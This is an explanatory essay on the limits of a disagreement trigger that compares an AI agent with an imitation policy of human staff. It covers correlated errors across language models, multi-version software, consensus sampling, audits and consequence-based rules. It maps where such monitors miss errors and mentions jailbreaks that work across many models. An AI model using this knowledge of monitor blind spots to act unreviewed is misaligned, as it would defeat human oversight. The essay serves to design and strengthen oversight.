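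The agent and the imitation policy can also inherit an error from a pretrained model they share. Suppose that model wrongly learned that a bank can always recall a transfer within a day, and the support desk's tickets never mention recalls. Training one copy to imitate the staff and another to satisfy customers would leave the error in both. In experiments with small mathematics models, *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors learned in pretraining.

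An operator can test whether errors are inherited in this way. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) collected 37,571 wrong answers from fine-tuned models and compared them with the pretrained models' top three answers. To measure how many matches would occur by chance, it shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among the questions that model got wrong.

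Two sound policies will still make the same mistake if they see the same incomplete or false information. If a courier's database wrongly lists a parcel as delivered, both will refuse the refund. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured this kind of effect in 15,600 annual reports by US companies. Four language models searched for numerical debt covenants, limits a borrower agrees to respect, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four read the same selected passages, typically about 12% of a document.

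Some companies state these limits only in an attached loan agreement. When Gun counted the models' findings from the attachments as well as the main report, each model's share of flagged reports rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Ignoring the attachments had made all the models wrong about the same reports, so comparing the models did not reveal the problem.

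Finally, harm may appear only when many ordinary decisions are added together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a trigger could not have identified the others, because every employer rejects three in four applicants, so no single rejection is unusual.

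### How often errors coincide

Let p₁ be the agent's error rate, p₂ the imitation policy's error rate, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong on the same decision is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each policy errs in 5% of cases, the formula gives these results:

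| Correlation ρ | Both policies wrong | Share of the agent's errors on which β is also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

In 100,000 decisions, independent errors would coincide 250 times. With a correlation of 0.6, they would coincide 3,100 times.

The trigger misses an error only if both policies favor the same wrong action. Suppose a parcel arrives broken and the right response is a replacement. The agent is certain to offer a refund, while the imitation policy assigns 97% probability to store credit, 2% to a replacement and 1% to a refund. Both policies are wrong, but the refund has a log ratio of 4.6 nats, so a trigger set at 3 nats flags it for review. If the imitation policy had assigned 97% to the refund, the log ratio would have been 0.03 and the refund would have been issued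 without review.

The chance that both policies are wrong must therefore be multiplied by the chance that they then choose the same action. If they do so 60% of the time, the 3.1% falls to about 1.9%. If the only options are to approve or refuse, there is only one way to be wrong, so the full 3.1% remains.

Whether the two policies have the same first choice is still only a rough guide to what the trigger misses. A trigger set at 3 nats also misses any wrong action that the imitation policy gives more than about a 5% chance, even if that policy's first choice is right.

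### Programs written independently

Engineers used disagreement as an alarm long before AI agents existed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Such designs work well only if separately written programs rarely make the same mistake.

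*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

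Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That error made one program fail 37 tests and another fail 231, including all 37 that the first program failed.

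The experiment shows that people working separately can make mistakes on the same difficult cases. An agent and an imitation policy built from the same pretrained model have much more in common than these programmers did, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

The tenfold excess does not measure how often a trigger would fail to fire, because Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same test whether or not the outputs matched. Each program produced 241 results per test, so two programs could fail the same test with different outputs, which a comparison would detect. Supporters of the multi-version method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper had concluded only that multi-version systems may be less reliable than independence would predict.

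### Similar mistakes across language models

Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the first leaderboard, which covered 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which covered 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

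The closest match to an agent and its own imitation policy is a pair of Llama models, one of which appears to have been built from the other's language model family. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. This is only one pair, and neither model was trained to imitate a particular group of people. The percentages also don't measure how often both models are wrong, which an operator needs to know.

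Agreement on wrong answers can be high in specialized fields too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of the probabilities behind each answer. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They average this over all questions and adjust for accuracy:

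similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42, where zero means they agree no more often than independent models would.

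Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models. If the same holds for an agent and its imitation policy, improving both would leave fewer errors, but the trigger would catch a smaller share of them. The study provides no direct evidence of this because it compared only models from different developers, to keep shared training from distorting the trend. That excluded pairs like an agent and the model it came from.

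None of these studies compared an agent's actions with predictions of what staff would do. An operator could make this comparison on several hundred tickets with known right answers, recording what the agent would do and what staff would be predicted to do, then counting how often both favor the same wrong action.

### Changing the imitation policy

An imitation policy built from another company's language model should share fewer errors with the agent, but the benefit may be small. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, based on verdicts read from the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%). With another method of reading the verdicts, different-family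 pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

An operator who accepts a less accurate imitation policy to lower its error correlation with the agent may gain nothing. Under the formula for coinciding errors, an imitation policy with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.4 is wrong together with the agent in 3.1% of cases, the same as one with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.6.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose models by how differently they write. They compressed pairs of responses together, as a computer compresses files, and measured how much structure they shared beyond their length and the characters they used. Groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable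 groups.

Training the imitation policy on another company's tickets could remove errors specific to one support desk. If the desk's own staff often quote the wrong refund deadline, a policy trained on the other company's tickets would probably give that answer a low probability, and the trigger would fire when the agent repeated it. But the trigger would also fire wherever the two companies' rules differ, and it would still miss misconceptions that both staffs share.

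Giving the imitation policy different information may help more than building it on a different model. When Gun ran two more models on the same selected passages, they behaved much like the first four. At the support desk, a second model given the same faulty delivery record will also refuse the refund, whoever built it. An imitation policy that is also given the driver's photograph of the doorstep might not refuse it.

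### Several references and abstention

An operator could also compare the agent with several imitation policies and call a person when they disagree. The consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues extends from two models to any number k. The operator assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method then accepts a sampled output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that output) / (average of all k probabilities)

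As in the two-model version, the method abstains after R rejections. Its chance of producing a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. Suppose one model would give out a customer's home address 50% of the time, and two others would each do so 0.1% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 1, the method gives out the address at most 0.1% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method with three sources of images, one of which produced images containing a hidden credit card number. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of harmful images could still have been as high as 12%.

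The method gives no protection against an error that all the models share. If all three quote the wrong refund deadline 60% of the time, the method can do so too, with no disagreement to make it abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that an attacker would have to plant a hidden flaw in more than k − s models, but that some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) already work on many models at once.

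Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, the effective number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6.

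All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. A check for disagreement would have caught the 22 items on which their wrong answers differed, but missed the 29 on which they all gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

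Disagreement between models is more useful as a reason to ask a person than as something to settle by vote. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Sending every disagreement to a lawyer would therefore have exposed nearly all the majority's mistakes, but the lawyer would have had to review every question on which even one model dissented.

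Agreement seems to be a poorer guide to correctness for the best models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

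### Triggers based on consequences

A rule based on consequences can catch a shared error because it does not depend on what the imitation policy would do. For instance, the support desk could hold every refund above $500, or stop using a standard answer if an unusual number of customers write back after receiving it. The second rule works only after some customers have received the bad answer, so it suits mistakes the desk can correct.

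Both rules miss small or invisible harms. A customer who hears the wrong refund deadline may throw the product away and never complain. The desk would have to compare its answers with the written policy to find the mistake.

When harm builds up over many decisions, the rule has to track the total. A support desk can limit the refunds paid to one bank account in a month, however ordinary each refund looks. In the hiring simulation, the important total is the number of applicants whom every employer rejects. No employer can calculate this from its own records, so a regulator or an industry body would have to combine every employer's records.

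### Auditing decisions that raised no alarm

A random audit checks a sample of the decisions that the trigger did not flag. It can find errors whatever their cause, as long as the auditor can recognize them.

Gun audited 220 annual reports in which all four models had found no debt covenant threshold. Separate models from Anthropic and OpenAI read each report in full and found thresholds in 16. After weighting the sample to represent all reports, the error rate was about 5%, or about 1% under a narrower definition of a threshold. Because most reports contain no threshold, even a low error rate meant that all four models had missed an estimated one in eight of the reports that did contain one.

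All 16 errors came from rules that the models shared, such as which passages they read or which clauses they were prompted to record. Auditors who read only the same passages would have missed many of these errors. Auditors at a support desk likewise need to check with the courier or the customer instead of rereading the agent's summary. Gun used language models as auditors, so the audit may also have missed errors that the auditors shared with the original four models.

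An audit that finds no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate, and the limit falls as more decisions are checked. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. After checking 3,000 decisions and finding no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If auditors recognize only half of the errors they see, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

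A limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 errors in a million decisions. That may be acceptable for misquoted deadlines, but it provides almost no information about rare catastrophes. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous, an audit of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including one. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million reviews without an error, which would cost $6 million at $2 each.

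Engineers met the same problem with life-critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates such software needs. It also argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at those rates.

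Auditors can make better use of their time by checking dangerous decisions more often. Suppose the support desk makes a million decisions a year, of which 3,000 permanently delete an account. A random sample of 3,000 decisions would include only about nine deletions. With the same effort, the auditors could check all 3,000 deletions.

A model can also help choose the sample. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of pairs of models to find false claims that both had accepted. Of the 10% of accepted claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. The detector was much less accurate on datasets it had not trained on, so part of any audit should remain random.

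Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true. At a support desk, a pair might be "this customer can still return the item" and "this customer can no longer return the item." If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot catch shared errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

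### The "no worse than humans" reply

One can reply that a trigger need not catch mistakes that people would make anyway, because its purpose is to find harmful changes caused by training for outcomes. If the staff already misquote the refund deadline in 60% of replies, an agent that misquotes it equally often has not made the service worse. The bound on unreviewed harm also takes human performance as its baseline. The remedy is to correct the staff's instructions, which would help customers whether a person or an agent answers them.

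This reply is reasonable when an agent takes over the same amount of work and each mistake does separate damage. It is weaker if the agent does far more work. A support desk that handles 1,000 tickets a day with a 5% error rate makes 50 mistakes. An agent that handles 100,000 at the same rate makes 5,000, and the log ratio stays at zero throughout. The agent also helps more customers, so the extra mistakes may be acceptable if the harm grows only in proportion to the number of tickets. But if the mistake is paying a certain kind of false claim, a fraudster who discovers it can repeat the claim thousands of times before anyone notices.

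An agent can also do more harm than people at the same error rate, because its mistakes are more uniform. Suppose each clerk wrongly refuses 20% of valid claims, independently of the other clerks. A customer who submits a valid claim three times then has a 0.8% chance of being refused every time. If an agent always refuses the same 20% of valid claims, 20% of customers are refused all three times, which is 25 times as many, and trying again never helps them.

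If the imitation policy gives every valid claim a 20% chance of refusal, a trigger set at 3 nats would miss all of the agent's refusals. The hiring simulation has the same structure. Each of its 20 employers rejects exactly three-quarters of applicants. If all the employers used one ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 0.3% if each employer used an independent random ranking.

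People also correct one another. A clerk who learns of a mistake from an angry customer can warn colleagues that afternoon, while an agent may repeat it until its developers intervene. An imitation policy trained on last year's tickets will still predict the old mistake, so the agent can repeat it without triggering a review, even after the staff have stopped making it.

The reply also assumes that the imitation policy is no worse than the people it imitates. The early models tested on TruthfulQA had learned from human writing, yet they gave false answers far more often than people did. An agent that gave the same false answers as such a model would not have been flagged for review.
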